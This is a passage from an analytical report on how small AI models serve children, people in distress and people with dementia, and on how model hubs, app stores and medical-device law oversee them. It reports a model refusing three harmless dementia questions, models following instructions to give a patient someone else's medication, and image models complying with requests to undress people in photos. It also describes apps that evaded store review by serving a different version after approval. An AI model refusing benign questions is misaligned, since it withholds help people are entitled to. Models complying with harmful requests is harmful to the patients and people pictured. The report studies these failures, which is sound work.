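Sprigler and colleagues ran one of the few tests here of published fine-tunes meant for emotional support. They ranked ten older open-weight models on 200 MentalChat16K questions, using the marking schemes from all three benchmarks. A general Mistral model came first under every scheme. ChatPsychiatrist, a counselling fine-tune, came sixth, and two versions of a companion chatbot called Samantha came joint fourth and eighth. These results show that a model with a name like ChatPsychiatrist isn't necessarily better at support than a general one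 of similar size, but they can't show whether the specialised training helped, because the study didn't compare each fine-tune with its own base.

### Older people and people with dementia

None of the benchmarks above targets older people. The closest material is a group of 41 conversations in HealthBench-Psych that clinicians classed as concerning memory and thinking. Some of the benchmark's conversations on this subject are questions about dementia rather than conversations with someone who has it. Claude Fable 5 refused three such questions, which asked about the biology or prevalence of diseases such as Alzheimer's.

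The robot study is somewhat relevant to Card C, the kitchen companion that reminds people to take their medicines. One instruction told the robot to give a patient the medication labelled for someone else. A person with dementia could ask for the wrong tablets just as directly, without meaning harm. Gemma 3 1B, the same size as the model on Card C, was among the 17 models that responded unethically to more than 80% of the instructions. However, those instructions came from an imagined user who wanted to cause harm, and the models may respond differently to a confused request.

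Someone with dementia may ask the same question ten times in an hour. The small models in KIDBench got worse over just five questions from a simulated child. No one has yet tested whether they would also respond less patiently, or change their answer, when an older person keeps asking about a pill.

### Sorting text and talking to people

Small models look much better when they only have to classify text. *Beyond Scale* (Jia, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters on mostly Reddit posts, using questions such as whether the writer was stressed or depressed. On yes-or-no questions, the small models averaged an F1 score of 0.64, compared with 0.66 for three larger models. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

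The group of larger models is a weak comparison because it includes two older models, Alpaca-7B and FLAN-T5-XXL. Without examples, GPT-4 beat every small model. It scored 0.70 on detecting suicide risk, against 0.63 for the best small model, Phi-3.5-mini, and 0.50 for a naive baseline. After seeing a few examples, Phi-3 overtook GPT-4 on stress, 0.81 to 0.78, but GPT-4 stayed ahead on depression. All the models did much worse at judging how severe a problem was.

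Fine-tuning can help with this kind of task. Zhang and colleagues report that Menta, their 4-billion-parameter classifier, did 15.2% better on average across six tasks than the best small models without fine-tuning. It also beat 13-billion-parameter models on depression and stress. Menta runs on a phone, so the posts never have to leave the device. A Space doesn't offer that privacy because it sends the visitor's words to a server.

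However, a model that classifies messages well is not necessarily good at talking to someone in distress. In the crisis study, GPT-4o mini agreed best with human experts among the three models tested as classifiers. As a conversation partner, it had the lowest average score of the five models, even though it graded its own replies. The team also found that models could label a message as a sign of crisis and still answer it as an ordinary request for information.

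When a sorting model helps a clinic decide whom to call first, staff can notice its mistakes, whereas a chatbot's mistakes go straight to the person who asked. A sorting tool that keeps all its data on the user's phone loses part of this advantage because it can warn only the user.

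## What do model hubs remove, label or restrict?

An uploader can publish a bedtime storyteller or a therapy chatbot on Hugging Face without running any of the tests above. How the hub responds depends on its content policy and a few tools, most of which it built for other problems, such as malicious code and sexual images.

### What Hugging Face's policy bans

Hugging Face's current content policy dates from 10 April 2025, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archived copy from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. The policy bans hate speech, harassment, terrorist material, sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors (ConductAtlas, *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*). It also bans malware, cryptomining and schemes that trade rewards for likes (ConductAtlas, *Prohibited Content Categories Including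 ML-Specific Restrictions*). These lists don't mention unverified claims that a model is safe for children.

The rule closest to covering untested safety claims is a ban on "intentionally deceptive Content". 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* quotes it from the policy. The ban would cover a start-up that invented a clinical trial. The student behind Card A probably believes that the storyteller is safe, so the card's untested claim is probably not a lie. To apply the rule, a moderator would need evidence of what the uploader knew.

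The policy also bans content that harms individuals. A moderator could apply this ban to a counselling model that encourages self-harm, but only after someone had shown the model doing so.

One reason for the gap is that Hugging Face wrote its policy around consent. *Announcing our new Community Policy*, from June 2023, describes the company's aim as protecting people's consent over what they see and how others represent them. That principle fits a fake nude well, but it fits less well when a parent consents to everything because they believe a false claim on a model card.

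Hugging Face could still act without a new rule, because its policy reserves the right to moderate other kinds of content as machine learning develops. It can remove a model, disable access to it or close the account. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content*, it can also lower a model's place in its listings. That could work well when a model's suitability claim is doubtful, since fewer parents would find the model but researchers could still download it. Uploaders who disagree with a decision can complain to the company or go to a certified dispute settlement body.

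Hugging Face's policy already requires uploaders, before they publish, to take appropriate steps to reduce the risk that others will use their content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face places no similar duty on people who recommend a model to children or patients.

### Reports from users

Anyone can report a model on Hugging Face from a menu on the model's page. Hugging Face's *Moderation* lists four reasons to choose from: an ethical issue, a legal issue, "not working" and "other". The report then opens a public discussion. According to *Moderation*, the moderation team will review reported comments, but for reported models the document mentions only the discussion.

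Suppose the kitchen companion on Card C tells a man with dementia to take a second tablet, and his daughter wants to report it. She could file the report under "ethical issue" or "other". Her post would be public, so it might warn other families, but she would have to either disclose her father's illness or leave out the details that make the report useful. She would also have to know that the model came from Hugging Face, and people who use a model through an app or a toy usually don't know where it came from.

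A report to the hub can expose a bad claim about what a model is suitable for, but usually only after the model has failed someone, and only if that person can trace the failure back to the hub.

### Gates, tags and scans

Hugging Face lets an uploader make a model "gated", so that people must request access before downloading it. Its documentation describes both manual and automatic approval. The uploader can reject a user at any time and download a list of everyone who asked. A careful team could use this to share a counselling model with clinicians only. But the uploader decides whether to add a gate, and someone who advertises an untested model as a therapist has little reason to want one. Rejecting a user who has already downloaded the model doesn't delete their copy.

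Tags also depend on the uploader. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes a "Not For All Audiences" tag that uploaders can add to their own work. Visitors must then click through a notice, which a ten-year-old can do as easily as an adult. Uploaders need no permission to describe their work as suitable for all audiences. A parent who finds no tag on a storytelling model learns only that the uploader didn't add one.

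Malware scanning is the only check here that doesn't rely on the uploader or on a complaint. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that the hub scans every file each time someone changes a repository. If the scanner flags a file, the repository's page warns visitors and advises the owner to remove the file. Some file formats for model weights can run hidden code when a user opens them, so the security company JFrog also scans for such code and analyses whether it is malicious, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. Another partner, Protect AI, also scans models, and users can see the results before they download, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety.

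None of these scanners would catch a false suitability claim, because they look for code that could damage a computer. A model that frightens a six-year-old can have files with no such code. Still, the scanners show that the hub can check millions of repositories automatically and put the results where users will see them, at least when each check takes little computing. Holding a few hundred test conversations with every model would take far more.

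### GitHub's rule on medical claims

GitHub, Microsoft's software-sharing site, comes closer to having a rule on suitability claims. Its misinformation policy bans "inaccurate or scientifically unsupported medical claims that endanger public health or safety", and GitHub considers disclaimers and citations to credible sources when it reviews a post.

The start-up behind Card B advertises a "CBT companion for anxiety and depression" without a trial. A GitHub reviewer could call that an unsupported medical claim, but would also have to find that it endangers health, and the line "Not a replacement for professional help" would count in the start-up's favour. Card A's "Safe for ages 6 and up" is not a medical claim, so it could only fall under the wider ban on false content likely to harm the public, which is harder to apply to one storyteller. The rule's text doesn't show how often GitHub enforces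 it against software projects.

GitHub has a separate rule for AI tools, which covers sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda and sexual images made without consent. To decide whether a project breaks this rule, GitHub looks at how the owner markets and configures the project, and at its README, which serves as a model card. This method would work well for suitability claims, because the problem lies in the combination of the model and its description. For example, the weights on Card A would raise no concern if the card described them as a story-writing experiment.

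### Why a model is harder to judge than a post

Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, compared how Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, a site for image-generation models, deal with harmful uploads. They argue that a model both contains content, since it can memorise and reproduce parts of its training data, and is a tool that other people can use in ways the uploader never planned. Social media moderators mostly weigh free expression against the harm a post does, but moderators of models must also consider what other people might do with them.

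One of their cases is GPT-4chan. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, trained an open language model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan. He let the chatbot post there anonymously more than 30,000 times, then uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in the browser. One graduate student prompted it with harmless tweets and got back a racial slur and an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

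Hugging Face had no content policy at the time. Three days after the upload, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that he didn't support the experiment but the model could stay if Kilcher added more disclaimers and switched off the browser demo. The staff later blocked access completely. A user objected that "a model is a tool", and researchers could have used this one to study or detect toxic speech.

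Delangue's first proposal kept the model available to experts and made it harder for everyone else to reach. That would be a sensible way to treat many models for vulnerable users, because a psychologist studying bad therapy bots needs the weights, while a teenager in distress is much more likely to use the browser demo.

A moderator can find and read a suitability claim in seconds. Checking whether it is true is harder, because the moderator has to run the model, and its answers vary from one run to the next. Four attempts were enough to show what GPT-4chan did, but a children's storytelling model might write two hundred pleasant stories before it mishandles a child's remark about being hit.

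### What hubs do under pressure

Outside complaints have prompted several of Hugging Face's known removals, with uneven results. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the hub took down models that made the Chinese president sing but kept similar ones of Joe Biden. A co-founder justified one removal partly by saying that the terms of another piece of software ruled out political uses. Gorwa and Veale treat the episode as licence enforcement. A hub could remove a therapy bot in the same way if the base model's licence forbade such use, but most popular models have permissive licences that don't.

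In 2025 the news site Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of tools for making sexual deepfakes of celebrities, but only shortly before it published *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. When the article appeared, Hugging Face had not banned the prolific uploaders whose accounts Transformer had reviewed. A Hugging Face spokesperson asked anyone who knew of such content to report it, but did not say whether the company was looking for it proactively when asked.

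The most thorough test of the hub's safeguards is *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), published in July 2026 by AI Forensics, a non-governmental organisation. Bouchaud and Semenzin collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each. For Spaces that produce images or video, they used a language model to check the source code for filters on users' inputs and on the outputs. Only 3% filtered the output, and none filtered the input. Most of these filters were the ready-made one that comes with the image generator Stable Diffusion and blocks explicit pictures.

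A language model can misread code, and this method misses safeguards inside the image model. The team therefore tested the models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces. They gave each one an AI-generated picture of a person and a short, plain request to undress the person, without using tricks to get around safeguards. Seven of the nine models complied, though the sample is small.

Bouchaud and Semenzin then set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests and returned only an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages and classed 73% as sexual. Of these, 83% sought to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor. The 73% covers only the team's own Spaces, and anyone who reworded a request after getting the error would count more than once. This makes it doubtful that 73% is a lower bound, which Bouchaud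 and Semenzin claim because they hadn't advertised the Spaces for sexual requests.

The audit did not cover chatbots, so the 3% is not direct evidence about a storytelling Space. It did expose a relevant weakness, which is that Hugging Face leaves safeguards to whoever builds each Space. The student behind Card A would have to think of adding them and of telling the model that it is talking to a child.

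Officials reacted within days. Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, referred the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the French police service for reporting illegal content online (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). The Commission said it was examining the findings and pointed to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and to parts of the AI Act that were about to apply (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*). Two years earlier, Gorwa and Veale had written that neither kind of law properly covered model marketplaces.

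US Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Delangue on 30 July, in a letter published on the Joint Economic Committee's website (2026). She asked what review a Space went through before it became public, how many Spaces Hugging Face had removed, and how people could report fake nudes of themselves to the company. She requested answers by 20 August. According to press reports she cited, Hugging Face had admitted a "gap" in the safeguards of some image-editing tools and said it was working to fix the problem. It had also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible.

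That is clearly true of models people download and run at home, but less convincing for Spaces, which run on the hub's own infrastructure. A single filter for all Spaces would be hard to build because each one runs its developer's code, but Hugging Face could require developers of image-editing Spaces to include a filter.

As of 21 October 2026, ConductAtlas had recorded no change to the written policy in response. The policy already banned these images, so any improvement would have to come from enforcement, which an archive of the text can't show. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) suggests that enforcement was still inconsistent in November. It reports that the hub had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, left similar ones online and not answered questions about the difference. EU law has changed, however, and a ban on AI systems that make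 sexual images of people without their consent began to apply in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*.

Model hubs have faced far less pressure over exaggerated claims about what a model is suitable for than over fake nudes. A fake nude has an identifiable victim and makes headlines, while a family that gets poor advice from a kitchen speaker may never find out that the advice was wrong.

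### Removed models that came back

In May 2025, Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people because payment processors pressured it. People had used such models to make pornography of others without their consent. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study of Civitai and Hugging Face, treats the sites that host these models as a root cause of the problem.

Civitai gave the uploaders short notice before it took the models down. 404 Media reported that users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. A lookup site helped people find the copies.

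The notice period made this easier, but a ban without notice wouldn't have removed the copies people already had. A ban on one hub also doesn't apply to others. If Hugging Face removed all 5,000 models, people with copies could upload them to ModelScope or share them directly.

Removal may work better against an untested therapy bot than against the Civitai models, which were archived by a community that badly wanted to keep them. Hardly anyone would bother to archive a dementia companion with 23 downloads. But the hobbyist could upload it again under a new name within minutes, and removal wouldn't affect compressed versions that other users had made, or the model inside an app or a toy.

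If a model card makes a suitability claim such as "Safe for ages 6 and up", the hub can ask the uploader to delete the claim without removing or restricting the model. Researchers would keep their access, and people would have little reason to repost the deleted claim. Copies of the card that had already spread elsewhere would still contain it.

### The hubs' case for doing little

In its ethics newsletter, Hugging Face argues that open development spreads power and lets many people study AI systems and look for harms, but concedes that openness means less control over risk. The previous section's evidence supports the claim about studying AI systems, since Han and Takahashi could compare published fine-tunes with their base models only because the hub had kept them all available.

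The hub's second argument is scale. Erfan and colleagues estimate that users added about 3,100 models a day in 2025. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 520 hours a day, or 65 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the week. Ten minutes is enough to read a model card and try a few prompts, but far too little to test how a model responds to a child in trouble.

Hubs also can't see what happens after a download. They don't know whether a counselling model went to a psychologist, a game developer or someone in despair, and Gorwa and Veale's account of models as tools explains why they can't tell from the file alone.

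These are good reasons not to make a hub vouch for how every model behaves, but much weaker reasons to ignore what uploaders write on their model cards. The claim "Your CBT companion for anxiety and depression" is on the hub's own page, where staff can read it without knowing who downloads the model. Only a fraction of uploaders make such claims, so the hub could search for them and skip most of the 3,100 new models a day, although choosing a reliable screening method is a problem. The hub has little legal incentive to look, because the hosting exemption generally protects a host until it knows about illegal content and fails to act.

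## What must an app built on such a model show before an app store lists it?

Apple's App Store and Google Play review apps before listing them, whereas a model hub publishes whatever an uploader sends. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* state that experts review every app. The start-up behind Card B sells a phone app that runs its counselling model, so it needs both companies' approval to reach most phone owners.

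Most of the requirements that affect such an app appear in Apple's guidelines and *Declare regulated medical device status*, and in Google's *Health Content and Services* and *Provide information for the Health apps declaration form*.

| Subject | Apple asks for | Google Play asks for | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health claims | The method behind any claim to measure health accurately, and a reminder to see a doctor | A list of the app's health features, a disclaimer, and a reminder to consult a professional | Reviewers at both stores |
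| Regulated fields such as healthcare | Submission by the organisation that provides the service, not by an individual | The same list of health features | Reviewers at both stores |
| Medical-device status | Yes or No, with a registration number and safety information for a Yes | A declaration, with proof of clearance on request | Apple accepts a No without evidence |
| Children's apps | No outside links or purchases without a parental gate, and almost no third-party tracking or advertising | Extra rules for any app that targets children | Reviewers at both stores |
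| Age rating | Honest answers to a questionnaire | Accurate answers about audience and content | Developers answer for themselves, and Google may remove an app for false answers |
| AI-generated content | A filter, a way to report content, a way to block abusive users, and contact details | A way to report offensive output inside the app | Apple can remove an app that leaves violating content up |

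App store requirements mostly concern paperwork, privacy and labelling. Apple's accuracy rule covers measurements such as blood pressure, so it doesn't affect a chatbot that only talks. The rules for the Kids Category, the App Store's section for children, keep advertisers away from children but set no standard for what a chatbot says to a child. Google's policy on AI-generated content adds to its general rules on child endangerment and deception, according to *AI in Mobile Applications*, a summary by the law firm Revera. An older version of Google's guidance on health apps comes closest to requiring proof. It lists the basis for a claimed benefit, such as evidence or standards, among the things a developer may need to describe.

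### Card B goes to the stores

The start-up is a company, so it probably meets Apple's rule that healthcare apps should come from a legal entity. The hobbyist behind Card C has no company, so a medicine reminder from them could fail under this rule.

The headline on Card B, "Your CBT companion for anxiety and depression", is a bigger problem. At 45 characters, it exceeds Apple's 30-character limit for app names, so it would go in the description. Apple requires descriptions to reflect the app accurately and forbids "unverifiable product claims" in subtitles. A strict reviewer could ask for evidence that the app helps with depression.

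Google's rules create a more obvious conflict with a headline about two illnesses. Unless the app is a regulated medical device, its description must state that it is "not a medical device" and that it "does not diagnose, treat, cure, or prevent any medical condition". This disclaimer appears to contradict the headline, so a reviewer could reject the app as misleading. The start-up could then change the headline to "Your companion for calmer days" and resubmit the app with the same model.

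Apple's question about whether an app is a regulated medical device would probably not stop the app from being listed. New apps have had to answer it since 26 March 2026, and developers of existing apps who haven't answered by early 2027 will be unable to submit updates, according to MacRumors' *Apple Requires App Developers to Declare Regulated Medical Device Status* (2026). The question applies to apps sold in the EU, the UK or the US that are in the Health & Fitness or Medical category, or whose developers report frequent medical or treatment information. A start-up would not be asked if it chose another category and reported less medical information, although Apple may move an app whose category is badly wrong.

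A developer who answers No only has to click Save. ORCHA, a company that assesses health apps and so has an interest in the matter, objects that self-declaration is not assurance. Apple's instructions support the objection. Under these instructions, an app is a regulated device if, for example, a regulator has cleared it, it carries an EU safety mark, or the developer has certified it. A start-up that has never considered the law would find that none of these applies and answer No in good faith, even if its app should be a regulated device.

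Google asks every developer to complete its health declaration, even for apps with no health features. Card B's app would go under "Mental and Behavioral Health", and a phone version of Card C under "Medication and Treatment Management". Google says it reviews the answers as part of app review, so a reviewer would at least know that an app offers counselling.

The reviewer then tries the app. Apple can reject any app that risks physical harm, and encouraging self-harm would surely qualify if the reviewer saw it. But neither Apple's guidelines nor Google's health policy requires a trial, a set of test conversations or a failure rate. A reviewer who types "I feel anxious" will probably get a kind answer, but the larger models in the crisis study had the most trouble with factual questions that hinted at a plan, and a reviewer has no particular reason to ask one.

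Apple's reviewers do reject some health apps. *App Rejected for Diabetes Risk Assessment*, a post on Apple's developer forum, describes repeated rejections of an app that estimates diabetes risk. The app had disclaimers and references to published research, but the reviewers asked for approval from the health authorities of every country where it would be offered. In *Medical Calculator Approval*, DougMartin complains about not being able to get specifics on how to get a medical calculator approved. These are one-sided accounts from annoyed developers, but they suggest that reviewers pay closer attention to apps that produce a number resembling a diagnosis or a dose. Card B would therefore be more likely to meet objections if it added a depression score.

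Approval also covers the app only as it was on the day of review. If the start-up keeps its model on a server, it can replace the model without sending the stores a new version. Apple's newest rule on the subject, 2.5.19, dated 16 October 2026, restates a ban on apps that behave differently after review (Rijo, 2026, *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*). That rule targets deception, and a start-up that retrains its model to sound warmer isn't deceiving anyone. But the new copy may be much less safe than the old one, as Paramkusham's finance models showed.

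### Apps that let the user load any model

Some apps provide a chat window and let the user choose a model to download from a hub. The store's reviewer can examine the app and perhaps a default model. Users download the other models later, and the app's developer made none of them. There are too many for a reviewer to test them all.

Two of Apple's rules come close to covering the models. Rule 2.5.2 forbids apps to download code that introduces or changes features. A developer can argue that downloading a model doesn't break this rule, because the model's parameters are data and the code that reads them is already in the app. But a new model can change what the app does much as new code would, for example from telling bedtime stories to offering therapy.

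Rule 4.7 covers software that isn't built into the app, including chatbots. The developer must take responsibility for this software, filter objectionable material, provide an index of what the app offers and restrict anything that exceeds the app's age rating. If a downloaded model counts as a chatbot, the developer of the shell is responsible for how Card A's storyteller treats a six-year-old. If the rule covers only chatbots that the developer chooses to offer, it doesn't apply to a model that the user finds on a hub. Neither rule mentions model weights, so reviewers have to decide whether downloaded models are covered.

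Claims about who a model is suitable for can get into such an app the same way. Apple reserves the words "For Kids" for apps in the Kids Category, but the rule applies to the app's own name, description and pictures. A shell that shows each model's card could display "Safe for ages 6 and up" after installation, even though no reviewer had read the claim. A developer could avoid this by offering a short, fixed list of models that a reviewer could try.

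### What gets past review

The clearest recent evidence on store review concerns "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, identified dozens of them on the App Store. *Apple's new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026) reports that in April the group found the store's own search suggestions and advertisements were leading users to such apps.

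A later WIRED investigation found a network of more than 400 connected domains and apps, many of which posed as everyday services such as language tuition or AI workout coaches. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes WIRED's account of how the apps worked. Once installed, an app contacted a server that controlled whether it showed an innocent version or an explicit one. Clicking an advertisement on Meta's platforms seemed to trigger the explicit version. The network had been publishing apps for about a year, at times dozens a week.

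These investigators went looking for bad apps, so we can't tell from their counts what share of bad apps gets through review, and they did not test health or children's apps. The case still matters for Card B because a reviewer who approves an app that depends on a server has seen only what the server sent that day. Tsai, who develops Mac apps, argues that review can police this kind of deception only after the fact.

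Vague rules add to the problem. Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run App Review, writes that he kept the guidelines "gray on purpose" so that reviewers could judge new kinds of apps. A reviewer can therefore stop a worrying therapy bot that breaks no specific rule. But Shoemaker also warns that developers can lose their accounts without learning what they did wrong, which would leave a careful start-up unsure what to fix.

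### Age checks at the store

In March 2025, Utah passed the first US state law requiring app stores to check users' ages, and Texas and Louisiana followed within months. These laws require a store to establish each user's age group, get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app, and tell the app's developer the user's age group.

The Texas law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but in December 2025 a federal judge, Robert Pitman, blocked it with a preliminary injunction, finding that it probably violated the right to free speech. He compared it to a law requiring every bookshop to check each customer's age at the door. Texas appealed. California passed a law in 2025 that uses a different method. From 2027, the operating system will ask for an age when someone sets up a device and pass an age group on to apps.

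Google is building similar tools without waiting for the courts. Its Age Signals system, which gives developers information about a user's age, was due to become available worldwide by the end of 2026 (Washenko, 2026, *Google Play is expanding age confirmation tools for app developers*). Since 26 August 2026, Google has also barred developers of anonymous chat apps from targeting children, according to its policy timeline. That rule seems to be about strangers talking to each other, so it wouldn't affect a bedtime storyteller.

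None of these measures tests a chatbot's answers, but an age signal could make them safer. The models that Arif and colleagues tested gave much better answers when told that the user was a child. A developer could put the signal into the model's hidden instructions, and a shell could do this for every model it loads. The signal would not help Card C's users, because knowing that someone is 82 doesn't show whether they have dementia.

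### One gate and the ways around it

App stores have more information about their developers than hubs do. Apple requires developers to give truthful, current information about who they are. According to ケータイ Watch's *Google Play、個人開発者の住所・電話番号も公開へ EU法対応で* (2026), all Google Play developers must state by 1 February 2027 whether they are traders, and the store will publish the addresses and phone numbers of individuals who earn money from their apps. A family harmed by Card B's app would have someone to contact, whereas a model on a hub may be traceable only to a username.

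Stores can also force developers to change their apps. Early in 2026 Apple warned Elon Musk's company xAI that it would remove the Grok chatbot if users could keep making sexual deepfakes with it. Apple approved an updated version only after xAI had added safeguards, according to IT之家's *苹果App Store新规落地，AI深度伪造迎来最严审核* (2026). Apple could also threaten to remove a counselling app that mishandled suicidal users, if someone brought Apple the evidence. Even if Apple removed the app, the model would stay on the hub, where other developers could still use it.

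The stores make money from the apps they police by selling advertising and taking a share of many purchases. The nudify apps in WIRED's investigation took payments through Apple Pay and Google Pay. Apple reports that the App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in fraudulent transactions in 2025, but that figure does not measure how well its app review catches bad advice.

A developer can also avoid full review. Android users can install apps from outside Google Play. In the EU and Japan, iPhone users can get apps from other marketplaces, and Apple checks those apps against a shorter list of rules. That list includes the rule on medical apps but not the Kids Category rules. In October 2026 Google announced a feature that will let people create and share their own apps through Google Play without a developer account, according to Impress Watch's *「自分のためのアプリ」をAIで作成、Google Play経由で実行可能に* (2026). The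 hobbyist behind Card C could use this feature to give relatives a medicine reminder.

Web apps don't need an app store, and Apple's guidelines point developers whose apps don't suit the App Store to the open internet. If Apple rejected Card B's app, the start-up could put the same model on a website or a Space under the original headline, and a teenager could open it in a phone browser that evening.

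## When does a chatbot count as a medical device?

The start-up behind Card B may need a regulator's permission to sell its model as a "CBT companion for anxiety and depression", but probably doesn't need it to sell the same model as a companion for stress. Medical-device law in the US, the EU and the UK starts from a product's intended purpose, and the main evidence of that purpose is what the maker says the product is for.

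The EU's highest court applied this principle in 2012 to a system that records electrical signals from the brain. It held that such a product is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose.

### What the law counts as a device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US. Under federal law, these include machines and related articles "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease", or in its cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention. Congress removed some software from this definition in 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). One exclusion covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. Another covers some software that advises health professionals who can check its reasoning, but not chatbots that talk to patients.

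The EU definition is slightly wider because it also includes monitoring, predicting and alleviating a disease, injury or other condition (European Commission, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a regulator can find the intended purpose in the label, the instructions, or any promotional material or statement, so a model card, a mental-health tag and a founder's social media post could all count as evidence of that purpose. The regulation does not cover software for lifestyle and wellbeing.

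The EU rules apply only to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the supplier charges for them. The start-up clearly meets this condition. The student and the hobbyist, who gave their models away and weren't running a business, could argue that they don't.

### The classes and the EU's Rule 11

Once a product counts as a device, its class determines how much its maker must prove. The US has three classes, from I (low risk) to III (high risk). FDA has put most AI devices in Class II, and their makers usually show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. A novel device of low or moderate risk can take the de novo route instead. A Class III device generally needs clinical evidence.

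The EU has four classes of medical device: I, IIa, IIb and III. Makers of most class I devices assess their own products. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must check the device before it goes on sale. The EU had only 51 notified bodies for this third-party conformity assessment in December 2025.

Rule 11 of the regulation sets the class for most software:

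1. If the software has no medical purpose, it isn't a device and the rule doesn't apply.
2. If it provides information that people use to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment, it is in class IIa or higher.
3. If those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, or lead to surgery, it is in class IIb. If they could cause death or irreversible harm, it is in class III.
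4. Software that monitors bodily processes is in class IIa, or in class IIb if it tracks vital signs and a change could mean immediate danger.
5. All other medical software is in class I.

On a strict reading, the chatbot from Card B's start-up would be in class III, because a user who asks it whether to stop taking an antidepressant is making a treatment decision, and the wrong one could be fatal. The start-up might argue that the chatbot only offers exercises and doesn't inform any decisions, which would put it in class I.

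The EU's coordination group of national regulators gives a similar example in its guidance on software. It puts a cognitive therapy program in class IIa if a specialist uses the output to choose the therapy. If the program makes its own diagnosis and uses it to adapt the treatment for depression, it falls in class III under a separate rule. The start-up has no specialist, so it can't assume its product belongs in class IIa.

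These classes may change. In December 2025 the Commission proposed amending the regulation, after an evaluation found that compliance costs were often disproportionate. About 90% of the sector's firms are small or medium-sized, so a two-person start-up is the kind of company the proposal is meant to help.

### Where FDA draws the wellness line

FDA doesn't plan to examine whether a health-related product is a device if its maker intends it only for general wellness and it poses a low risk to users and others. *General Wellness* (2026), guidance that FDA revised in January, sets out this policy. The policy is partly enforcement discretion, since some of these products may legally be devices.

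The first test depends largely on wording. A product that "helps treat an anxiety disorder" fails, but one that tracks sleep, work and exercise can pass if its maker says it "may help living well with anxiety" as part of a healthy lifestyle. A maker who names a chronic illness must say either "may help living well with" or "may help to reduce the risk of", and the link between lifestyle and illness must be well accepted. Makers who mention only stress, relaxation, sleep or self-esteem don't need either phrase.

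The second test suits physical products much better than chatbots. FDA asks whether the product pierces the skin, whether it is an implant, and whether its technology is risky without specific controls. Its examples of risky products include sunlamps, lasers and nerve stimulators, but no program that gives a suicidal person bad advice. A regulator could reasonably decide that such a program is risky without controls, but a start-up could just as easily conclude from the examples that its chatbot is safe.

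The 2026 revision mostly concerned wearables, such as wristbands that estimate blood pressure, according to the law firm Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026). In the new passages, FDA also rules out products whose advertising, interface or functions refer to specific diseases or guide treatment. Read literally, this would conflict with the permitted phrase about living well with anxiety. The passages are part of a discussion of sensors, so FDA probably meant them for products that measure the body, but the guidance has no chatbot example to confirm this.

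### No authorised chatbot for mental health

A spokesperson for FDA's parent department told the trade publication MedTech Dive in September 2026 that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI in them, but none that uses generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images. That means it had authorised no generative AI chatbot for anxiety, depression or any other mental health condition. However, the consultancy Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* points out that FDA has cleared a device from UpDoc with a voice agent, though the agent has a limited role and the device doesn't provide therapy.

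In November 2025, FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss generative AI in devices for mental health. Experts at the meeting worried about people turning to unregulated chatbots for support. William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the committee that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. He cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users had used the models for their mental health. FDA has since added guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices to its list of planned documents.

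An FDA pilot lets a few companies offer products that the agency has not authorised. It is limited to certain patients in Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, and to treatment that a clinician supervises. Depression and anxiety are among the eligible conditions. According to FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the agency may choose not to enforce some requirements, including premarket authorisation, while it collects data on how the devices perform. FDA expects the companies to apply for authorisation eventually.

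One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy in 20-minute phone calls with an AI voice. Clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts and can take over, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. Limbic's chief executive told the publication that the company had submitted over 100 pages of documents, including nine peer-reviewed studies. Another participant, SonderMind, offers an app to use alongside therapy or medication. According to MedTech Dive, it carries a warning against use by people who are suicidal, manic or psychotic, or who have post-traumatic stress disorder.

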